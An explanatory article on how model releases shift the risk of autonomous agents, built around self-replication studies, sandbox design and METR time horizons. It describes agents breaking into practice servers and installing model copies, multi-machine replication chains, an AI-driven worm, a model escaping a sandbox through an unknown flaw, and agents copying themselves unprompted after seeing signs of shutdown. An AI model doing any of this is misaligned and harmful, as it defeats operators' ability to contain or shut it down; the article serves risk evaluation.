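# How New AI Model Releases Change the Risk of Letting Agents Act on Their Own

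## What makes an agent risky, and what can change when a new model replaces the old one?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Most of today's agents use large language models, which take in text and produce text. Such a model can act only when other software turns its text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, put out a new named version, or release, every few months.

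An agent can do damage faster than a person can follow. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI calls the extreme case "loss of control", which means, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt a system. Most decisions about agents are smaller, such as which files, passwords and network connections an agent gets and how long it works unsupervised. People usually make these decisions with one model in mind, and a few months later a different model is doing the work.

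### One task, from instruction to finished change

The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, passes on the model's commands and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, is a harness, and the model inside it is Claude.

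Suppose a programmer opens a project folder and tells an agent to "fix the failing tests". Tests are small programs that check whether a larger one works. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent would probably run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. After each command, the harness returns the output to the model, which uses it to choose the next step instead of following a script written beforehand.

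Programmers give an agent access almost without noticing. When a programmer starts Claude Code in a folder, the agent can reach that folder and everything below it, and through the terminal it can run any command the programmer could run. The task needs only a handful of those commands, but the agent also gets the rest, including the ones that delete files.

An agent may also need credentials, such as a database password for running a test. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, as a precaution, the cloud version of Codex, the company's coding agent, makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that lets the agent send finished code to a repository without handling the token that authorises the transfer.

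Network access also affects an agent's risk. If a test fails because a software package is missing, the obvious remedy is to download it. Codex keeps the network off by default and asks before it runs a command that needs a connection. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's internal managed policy, which lets the agent reach expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

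The least visible kind of access is the time an agent spends working unsupervised. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before each edit and command. In auto mode, which is the default in recent versions, a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. One reason for this default is that constant approval requests tire people until they stop paying attention to them, which Anthropic acknowledges, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). But with fewer interruptions, a mistake can go further before anyone sees it, and Claude Code can undo the agent's file edits but not its changes to a remote database.

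Access covers the systems, credentials, network connections and unsupervised time that an agent gets. A common way to limit access is a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI separates the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask for approval.

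### The model changes and the settings stay

Anthropic's *Model configuration* includes a sample settings file for Claude Code that is a few lines long. One entry lists a command that the agent may run without asking, and another selects the model with the word "opus".

That word is an alias for the newest Opus model on Anthropic's own service, and a Claude Code update in 2026 moved it to Opus 5.5. On Microsoft's cloud service, it still selects the older Opus 4.6. A company can therefore receive a new model without editing its settings, and its list of permitted commands then applies to a model that the list's author never tried. A full model name keeps referring to the same model, because Anthropic releases each update under a new name. For companies that run Claude Code through outside cloud providers, Anthropic recommends specifying the exact version so that they control when their users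 switch models.

A new model can behave quite differently from the old one even when the settings stay the same. *Build or Adopt?* (2026), a study of agents that test car software at Volvo, warns that a new model may break an instruction into different steps, declare the work finished earlier or later, or repeat an action that its predecessor took once. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit of how much text it could hold at once, so they added resets to the harness. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, it no longer did this, and the resets were unnecessary.

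An outdated restriction is more serious than a useless reset, which does little harm. The same engineers link the two, writing that harnesses encode assumptions about what the model cannot do. Giving an agent a token with narrow permissions depends on such an assumption, because it is safe only while the model can do little harm with those permissions.

The harness can also change while the model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can alter which tools an agent has, how much of the history the model sees and when the work ends. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 programming tasks (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. These counts are too small to establish the size of the gap, but they are enough to make a comparison between two releases unreliable if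 the harness also changed. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a safety test for agents, concludes that safety is a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. Calling a model safe without naming the harness and environment leaves out much of what determines whether it is safe.

### Ability, refusal and overstepping

Three things about a model can change between releases, and they need not move together.

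Ability is how often a model succeeds at a task when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar philosophical definition, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". The definition includes trying because a model that declines every request to write an attack program may still be able to write one.

Refusal is a model declining a task that somebody asked it to do. Overstepping is a model taking an action that nobody asked for and that the task or its owner did not authorise. Both concern willingness, meaning how often a model tries, which many papers call propensity. If a person asks for software that spreads from machine to machine, the model can recognise the danger from the request. But if a person asks an agent to repair a test, and the agent finds that it lacks a password and searches the programmer's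 private folders for one, the request was harmless and the problem is a step the model chose itself. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not obviously teach it to avoid unauthorised steps in harmless tasks.

A single success rate can blur the difference between what a system is able to do and what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which would do worse at persuasion tasks than its skill suggests. The score alone would not show whether the system lacked the skill or the tendency. If the next release scores higher, either may have increased.

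Some tests separate an agent's willingness to take a risky action from its ability to take it. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives a model a job that either a safe tool or a harmful tool would complete, then applies pressure through follow-up messages. The harmful tools only simulate dangerous capabilities, so using them takes no special skill, and choosing one reflects willingness alone. Anthropic's Siren test is closer to ordinary work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), the agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something useful just outside. Because getting out is easy, the test mostly measures whether the agent chooses to do it.

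### Three factors, and what access adds

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, divide the risk they study into whether an AI system seeks to do the thing and whether it can if it tries. With a third factor for whatever stands in the way, the division becomes a formula for one run, a run being one attempt at a task from start to finish:

*chance of harm per run = chance the agent tries × chance it succeeds if it tries × chance nothing stops it*

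In one of their experiments, the researchers told agents outright to break into a practice server and set up a working copy of a model there. An agent running on Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied in 47 of 124 runs and refused in the rest. It produced a working copy in 9 of those 47 runs. The first factor is therefore about 38% and the second about 19%. The third was one by design, because the harness approved every command automatically and the server had no defences. The product of the three is about 7%, or 9 runs in 124.

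The 38% describes an agent that was told to self-replicate. The first factor would probably be far smaller for an agent acting without such an instruction, since Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations. The 19% is therefore relevant to a company worried about malicious users, but it probably overstates the risk for a company worried about its own agents replicating unprompted.

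Access increases risk in two ways, by allowing more runs and by raising the damage each harmful run can do. If one run in 10,000 were harmful (an invented figure), a team that makes 1,000 runs a year would have roughly a 10% chance of seeing at least one harmful run. A company that makes 20,000 would have about an 86% chance with the same model and settings. Both percentages treat runs as independent. If harmful runs cluster, for example because one bad prompt is sent a hundred times, the chance of seeing any is lower at the same average rate, but several tend to occur together. Access also determines how much damage a harmful run can do. An agent confined to a project folder can ruin the folder, which a backup will restore, but an agent with permission to publish the finished program can make a service unavailable to its customers.

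Multiplying the factors is sound only if they were all measured under the same conditions. In practice they come from separate tests, and they are not independent.

Failure can raise the first factor, the likelihood that an agent oversteps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns testers that an agent will often look for other ways to finish when its target is offline or its task is impossible. A block can have the same effect. Exame reports that Anthropic's documentation tells customers to expect an agent to try another route after it is blocked. The documentation adds that a model's behaviour is not a security control.

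Greater ability can raise the third factor. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a sealed sandbox during a test. How well a sandbox holds depends partly on the model inside it, so a figure measured with last year's model may understate the risk with this year's. The formula is therefore better for showing where a new release has changed the risk than for predicting how often harm will occur.

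### Why tests often run with the safeguards off

In commercial products, much of the third factor comes from safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that check an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic runs them in real time on what customers send to Claude and what Claude sends back, for example to stop it from writing malware. In Claude Code, a flagged request to a Fable model goes to a different model, so the model can change in the middle of a task.

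When a classifier blocks an attempt, testers can't see whether the attempt would have worked. Anthropic therefore reduces these safeguards in the models it gives to outside testers of hacking ability. The results show what the model can do and, in tests such as Siren, what it is inclined to do. They don't estimate everyday behaviour, as Exame notes of Siren, and they will usually look worse than what customers of the protected product experience.

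That reassurance does not apply in every case. Anthropic also lets some early partners work with reduced safeguards. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so people can use it without a developer's classifier. The model's training to refuse is also weak protection because, as Air and colleagues point out, further training can remove it. Planning for open-weight models should therefore use the figure with the safeguards off.

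Developers publish many of these results in a system card, a report released with a model that covers its abilities, behaviour and safety tests. A system card is the developer's own account and describes only one release, so a company can learn little from last year's card about the model that an alias now selects.

### Why self-replication serves as a test case

Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of a model on another machine. In their experiments, Air and colleagues count a run as a success once the copy answers requests. Claude and GPT agents cannot reach their own weights, so in those runs they copied a Qwen model instead of their own.

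An operator can stop an ordinary agent by closing its sandbox or cancelling its credentials. A copy on someone else's machine has its own weights and harness and needs neither the sandbox nor the credentials, so Air and colleagues stress that containing it means disabling every copy. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas organisations typically take 10 days to notice an intrusion, according to a 2024 estimate they cite from the security firm Mandiant. In the formula, the third factor now depends on how well other people's machines are defended, and each successful copy can start further runs that nobody authorised.

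The task is also useful for comparing releases. It requires several skills in sequence, from breaking in to starting the copy, and Air and colleagues tested successive models on the same steps and counted refusals separately. Among runs without a refusal, the success rate for Anthropic's Opus models rose from 6% for the May 2025 release to 81% for the February 2026 release.

Those rates are for easy targets. Each practice server had a single simple weakness, which the agent had to find itself, but the researchers gave it the server's address. A copy also needs a machine with powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the open internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both suitable and poorly defended. They did not test whether an agent could do this.

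## How much better have models become at copying themselves to other machines?

Early tests of self-replication measured the skills it requires separately. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four skills: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on another machine, and keeping the copy running for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the individual tasks and were improving quickly.

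Some RepliBench scores make models look more reliable than they are. Air and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but it had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. An agent that succeeds in 7% of its attempts would pass such a test about half the time.

AISI found that models did well at the parts of the task that involve obtaining computing power, including navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to set up copies and keep them running. Even so, Air and colleagues report that AISI measured a rise in overall scores from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI does not claim that a model able to do every part could complete the whole task, because a real attempt requires combining them.

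### Copying with access already given

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process, except that the agent didn't have to break into another machine. Their first study, from December 2024, used two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials and Alibaba's did so in nine of ten.

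In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 32 models, again with ten trials each. The agent had to set up a separate, running copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device it could access. The researchers gave it the goal but no procedure, so it had to work out which software was missing, move its files across, and start the model and the harness.

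Eleven of the 32 models succeeded in copying themselves. The success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate from the same study for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, so size was not the only factor. The figures are rough, because one success in ten trials is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 40%.

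Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models because an agent running on a closed model, and any copy of it, would stop if the developer, such as OpenAI, switched off its servers. They also report some runs in which an agent copied itself without being told to, after finding signs of a planned shutdown during an unrelated job. Those runs concern agents' willingness to copy themselves, rather than the ability measured by the 11 out of 32 result.

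The Fudan results do not form a single trend with later ones. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had a 90% success rate in the 2024 study, while a newer and larger Qwen model reached only 19% in Air and colleagues' 2026 study. The task in the 2026 study was longer and began with breaking into the other machine.

### A break-in and a copy in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, made more than 1,000 runs for a May 2026 study. To their knowledge, it is the first study in which an AI model broke into a machine and copied itself there from start to finish.

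Each run in the main experiment used two containers, which are isolated software environments, on a server with graphics processors (GPUs). One held the agent and the files of a Qwen model, and the other ran a small web application with a security flaw. The researchers told the agent in a single prompt to take over the second container and set up a working copy of the model there, and nobody intervened after that.

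The researchers tracked eight milestones:

1. The agent finds the web application.
2. It obtains login details.
3. It logs in to the machine.
4. It gains full control of the machine.
5. It finds the model's files on its own machine.
6. It gets the weights onto the new machine.
7. It starts the software that runs the model.
8. The copy answers a request.

A run counted as a success only if it reached the eighth. The copy did not have to launch an attack of its own, which Air and colleagues tested separately.

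Each target had a single simple flaw and lacked the protections that a company would normally add, such as a firewall for web traffic or software that detects intruders. Each application also stored the login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do, so an intruder would usually have more work to do at that point. The flaws were realistic in that they belong to four types that regularly appear in reports on commercial software.

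The Claude and GPT agents did the whole job in one session, using a simple harness that gave them a command line. The Qwen agents used publicly available harnesses and handed the copying to a second agent. The second agent started with an empty context (the text a model can hold at once), while a single agent doing the whole job might have filled its context.

### Success rates from release to release

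The table below covers runs against the first of Palisade's targets, excluding those in which the model refused. The last column gives a 95% interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the count. The intervals are calculated from the counts with Wilson's method, which Air and colleagues also use.

| Agent's model | Model it copied | Working copies | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
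| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 1.5–18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 8–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 65–90% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0–4% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 20–50% |
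| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 10–33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0–13% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 5–29% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 22–47% |

All six Claude and GPT releases took the same test and had the same model to copy, so the differences in their results come mostly from the agents' models or from chance. Chance could explain the change from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, whose intervals overlap, but it is very unlikely to explain the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which came out three months later. The GPT results show a similar pattern, with no working copies in 132 runs across two earlier releases and 12 in 36 runs with GPT-5.4. The older Claude and GPT models could already take over the server in most runs, so nearly all of the improvement was in copying the model.

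The 81% is a poor guide to how fast a system would spread, because the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen's weights instead of their own. If an Opus 4.6 agent installs Qwen3.5-122B, the next attack would come from that Qwen model, which succeeded in 19% of runs against the same target.

The evidence of progress among the Qwen models is weaker. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded four times, while its same-size predecessor never did. If the two models were equally good, all four successes would still come from the newer one about 9% of the time. The smallest model, Qwen3.6-27B, had the highest success rate of the four models, but its interval overlaps that of the much larger Qwen3.5-122B.

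Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both reached 33%. Air and colleagues stress this match, but the comparison is loose because the two models worked in different harnesses and the Qwen agent could hand over half the job. It also copied its own files, which are smaller than the roughly 119 gigabytes that GPT-5.4 had to put in place. The cost finding is firmer. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single data-centre GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, while Qwen3.5-122B needs a pair of more powerful GPUs at $5 to $8 an hour.

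A determined person could probably get higher rates on the same targets. Air and colleagues did not tune the harnesses or train any model for the task. They attribute most failures in the copying phase to sessions that ran out of context or file transfers that timed out, and they don't regard either as a limit of the model's ability. All the rates would probably be lower on defended machines.

### Copies that make further copies

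A copy is more dangerous if it can copy itself again. Air and colleagues tested whether copies could do this by saving the state of a machine that an agent had taken over, starting the copy on it, and giving the copy a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs at the second step (9%) and, at the third step, in 6 of the 94 runs where it didn't refuse (6%).

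They also ran a chain without saved states, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. It broke into the second, installed itself and passed on the prompt, and the copy did the same to the next machine. The researchers stopped the chain when it reached the fourth machine, after 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working and could have continued.

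The four-machine chain shows that such spread is possible, but not how often it would succeed. If each step had the same 33% success rate as Qwen3.6-27B had on the first target, three steps in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. In a variant where the agent itself had to launch the next attack, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

A population of copies grows only if each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33%, each copy needs more than three suitable targets within reach, and at 6% it needs about 17. How fast an AI system would spread therefore depends on the supply of weak machines as well as on the model. Palisade supplied the weak machines in its tests.

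In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm on a whole network. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Theirs uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each target, and it runs the model on machines it has already taken over. The test network mixed Linux machines, Windows machines and small connected devices, with weaknesses common in company networks.

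The worm took over nearly three-quarters of this simulated corporate network in a week without human help, according to Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the worm's success rate at about 80% for finding weaknesses and about 53% for the next stage. These results show that an AI-driven worm can cross a network with more than one kind of machine. They do not measure how much any particular model release contributed, because people designed the program to spread and the model was one component of it.

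### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

Palisade's copies need expensive GPUs. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether AI models could instead spread across household electronics, which are far more numerous and often badly secured. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the experiments in detail.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware, which ranged from hobbyist boards and Apple computers to data-centre chips. In another, the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model, Gemma4-26B, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 20-token sentence would take almost a minute.

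The experiment closest to Palisade's used eight emulated Android devices in Google's cloud. The researchers made the devices trivial to break into by leaving a control connection open on each, with no password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. With so few trials, the true rate of reaching all eight could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

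GLM-5.2's files take up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about one-ninetieth of its size, on each device instead of copying itself. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but did not make useful requests.

The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* carries a Reuters report that GLM-5.2 "and stronger models" could do the full sequence. The two accounts agree if the stronger models were closed. Either way, none of the models small enough to fit on the devices could spread unaided.

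Even a small model that could complete every step would be slow. Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up and Gemma4-26B would need 71 to 150. Tom's Hardware points out that a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes. The reward for an attacker would also be modest. Anthropic estimates that a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million infected devices, could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B, but their combined output would equal that of roughly 40 data-centre GPUs.

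### Would it work outside the laboratory?

Critics have objected most to the targets. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, comparing Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly." He values the research but expects the outcome to look much less frightening in a company network with even medium monitoring.

Air and colleagues concede that their targets lack real defences, but say that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that skill at break-ins is advancing separately. This is a good defence of the copying results, but it does not make the overall percentages more realistic. If Opus 4.6 could take over only one in ten real servers, and then copied the model as reliably as it did in the test, its overall success rate would be about 8% instead of 81%.

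Copying a language model across a monitored company network would also probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic, because it means moving hundreds of gigabytes, according to experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle, since a new copy involves a large transfer and an unusual load on the GPUs. But they add that such transfers are routine for organisations that work with AI, and that the agents in their tests moved and configured the files differently from run to run, so there is no single pattern to look for.

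Which side is right depends on the organisation. In an accounting firm, a sudden transfer of 119 gigabytes followed by a new model server should stand out. In an AI company, the same activity might look routine. AI companies are also more likely to own GPUs that can run the copy, so the noise argument is often weakest where suitable machines are available.

The shortage of suitable machines is an obstacle for copies like Palisade's, but less of one for other designs. Guan and colleagues' worm can run its model on some machines and use others to extend its reach. Anthropic also notes that a spreading system does not need a model on every device. Air and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as capable models shrink and more organisations install GPUs.

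Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, questions how new the threat is. He co-wrote a study of Mirai, malware that took over routers and cameras and helped knock much of the internet offline in 2016 without any AI. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he explains that Mirai already worked on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new type of chip. AI could take over that work, which would shift costs between attackers and defenders. He does not think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly.

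Guan and colleagues also see a change in costs, because their worm runs on stolen computing power and each new infection costs the attacker nothing. That was already largely true of conventional worms, which spread by themselves once released. The difference is that the model tailors an attack to each target, which previously took a skilled person's time.

Bailey also disputes the word "self-replicating". In Anthropic's design, several devices can share one model, and he expects a real AI botnet to install a small program that takes its instructions from elsewhere. His objection is reasonable under a strict definition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report from Shanghai AI Lab, requires a complete working replica on other machines, including the weights, the application code and the software needed to run them. The Qwen agents in Palisade's study met that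 standard, but GLM-5.2 and the Claude and GPT agents did not, because each installed a model other than its own.

Self-replication is much easier under looser definitions. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source framework that calls a language model. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the text files, without copying the model's weights. But the copy depends more on outside resources, so the company that provides the model may be able to cut it off.

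A model could also try to reproduce by training a successor on its own output. Hintze (2026) finds in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that small models can replicate and evolve this way in principle, but that it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model. Air and colleagues, however, list training a smaller substitute among the ways a capable system might reduce the hardware it needs. A closed model such as Claude still faces an extra barrier to copying itself, because it would first have to obtain its own weights.

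That barrier does not protect against people who use open-weight models. Every model that completed Palisade's task is available to the public as a download or paid service. Watkins, an expert cited by Live Science, considers human attackers a more immediate worry than AI systems that roam the internet by themselves. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, is more worried about the AI systems. He told The Guardian that the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Palisade's results support Watkins's concern more directly, since its agents acted on instructions.

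### When small models might manage it alone

Anthropic projects that a model with about 30 billion parameters could reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026. The projection assumes that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, will continue their past trend. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget he would have guessed the summer of 2027, but he thinks Anthropic may have better information.

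Pan and colleagues' results give some support to using a general score to predict whether a model can replicate. In their tests, only models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a public benchmark of general ability, replicated themselves. But that threshold may not apply to other models or harnesses, and the task was easier because the agent already had access to the target.

The larger models' uneven improvement is a reason to treat any exact date with caution. Opus models went from 16% to 81% on Palisade's test in three months, after a much smaller change over the previous six. A forecast that assumes steady improvement could predict a jump like that months too early or too late.

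## Why can ability jump between two releases when overall progress is steady?

A long task can turn gradual improvement into a sudden one, because an agent finishes only if it gets through every step. Its chance of finishing is the product of its chances at the separate steps, where each chance counts only the runs that got that far:

*chance of finishing = chance at step 1 × chance at step 2 × … × chance at the last step*

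If an agent fails each step of a ten-step task 20% of the time, it finishes about 11% of its runs. If the next release halves the failure rate at each step, the agent finishes 35%, and two more halvings raise that to 60% and then 78%. Over the same four releases, the success rate at each step rises only gradually, from 80% to 97.5%.

As a rule of thumb, halving the failure rate at every step raises the chance of finishing a task to roughly the square root of its old value, so 1% becomes 10% and 25% becomes 50%. This is because the better agent is about as likely to finish the task twice in a row as the old agent was to finish it once.

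METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, found in its tests that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). Recovering from mistakes matters too, because an agent that notices a failure can try the step again. If a command works half the time, an agent that can make three independent tries gets past that step in 87.5% of runs.

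### Which steps the Opus models improved

The milestone counts that Air and colleagues published for Palisade's self-replication test show the multiplication at work. The table leaves out refusals.

| Agent's model | Runs | Took control of the machine | Found the model's files | Moved the weights | Started the server | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
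| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 42 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 78 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 |

(GPT-5.1 found the files in more runs than it took control because an agent can look for them before it breaks in.)

After the break-in, Opus 4's success rates at the four remaining steps were 0.97, 0.23, 0.50 and 0.50, which multiply to 6%. Opus 4.5 always found the files, and its rates at the other three steps were 0.86, 0.81 and 0.23, or 16% overall. Opus 4.6 finished 81% of its 36 runs. It failed once at taking control, once at starting the server (a success rate of 0.97) and five times at the last step (0.85).

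All three models broke in nearly every time, so the whole gain came from being better at moving large files and getting a model server to run. This is ordinary engineering that any company hosting its own model has to do. A test of hacking skill alone, on targets this easy, would have shown no difference between the three models.

Small, even gains at every step cannot account for the second jump. By the rule of thumb, halving the failure rates once would raise Opus 4.5's success rate from 16% to 40%, halving them twice would raise it to 63%, and three times to 80%. The jump would therefore require three halvings in three months, after less than one in the previous six months. A simpler explanation is that Opus 4.5 had one bad step left, the last, where 20 of its 26 servers never answered. When the other steps are mostly reliable, fixing the unreliable one raises the overall success rate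 almost in proportion.

The timing of the jump also depends on what the researchers counted as success. If they had only required the server to start, the three Opus models would have scored 11%, 70% and 94%, and the jump would have come one release earlier. Opus 4.5 was already much better than Opus 4, but most of that improvement did not show in the final score.

The rates for the later steps are based on few runs. Only four Opus 4 runs reached the last step, and two of them succeeded. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 85%, so Opus 4.5 was not necessarily worse at that step.

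Hard limits can also cause jumps. In Palisade's test, most late failures happened because the model's context filled up or a transfer timed out. A session fails completely if it needs even slightly more text than the model can hold, so a model that uses slightly less text could finish many more runs. The milestone counts do not show how much of Opus 4.6's gain came about this way.

Other models failed at different steps, so the fix that would help one most would do little for another. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 together moved the weights in 42 runs but started a server in only one, whereas GPT-5.4 started 12 servers in 29 runs. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 30 runs but launched the second agent it needed for the copying in only 15 of them. Qwen3.6-27B launched a second agent in 27 of 28 runs but then failed to start the server in 11 of them.

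### How success falls as tasks get longer

METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and times them, then has an agent attempt each task six times. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long the agent works, since an agent usually works several times faster than a person.

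For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length. The model nearly always completes very short tasks and nearly always fails very long ones, with a slope in between. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as an equation, in which *t* is the time a person needs:

*log(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = a − b × log₂(t)*

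The number *a* is higher for more capable models, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the right-hand side is zero.

As a made-up example, suppose that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a half-hour horizon then has an 11% chance of completing a four-hour task. Successive doublings of the horizon raise that chance to 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. Progress on the task looks slow, then fast, then slow again, even though the horizon grows at a steady pace.

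But no single doubling in this example adds more than 17 percentage points, and a rise from 16% to 81% would take more than four doublings. The fitted curve is too gradual to explain Palisade's result because it averages over many tasks, and success on an individual task changes much more abruptly. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

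Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, found much the same with 30 capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which the agent must break into a practice system to find hidden text. In the simplest harness, with three attempts at each exercise, GPT-4.1 solved nine of the 30 at least once and GPT-5 solved 19. GPT-5 solved 12 exercises in all three attempts and 11 in none, so its results were mixed on only seven.

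If a given model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at most tasks, then when the success rate on a task changes between releases, it will often change a great deal. The smooth curve of overall progress shows how many tasks have switched from failure to success, but not which will switch next.

When Bouchari and colleagues gave GPT-5 a harness with a separate planner and a second model to check each action, the number of exercises it solved at least once stayed at 19, but the number it solved every time rose from 12 to 16. An agent could therefore become dependable at a task without a new model release.

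### What the general measures recorded

METR's time horizons for the three Opus models show a different pattern from Palisade's test. Opus 4 had a horizon of about 80 minutes, according to the forum thread *tdko's shortform*. The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Opus 4.5. Lee (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

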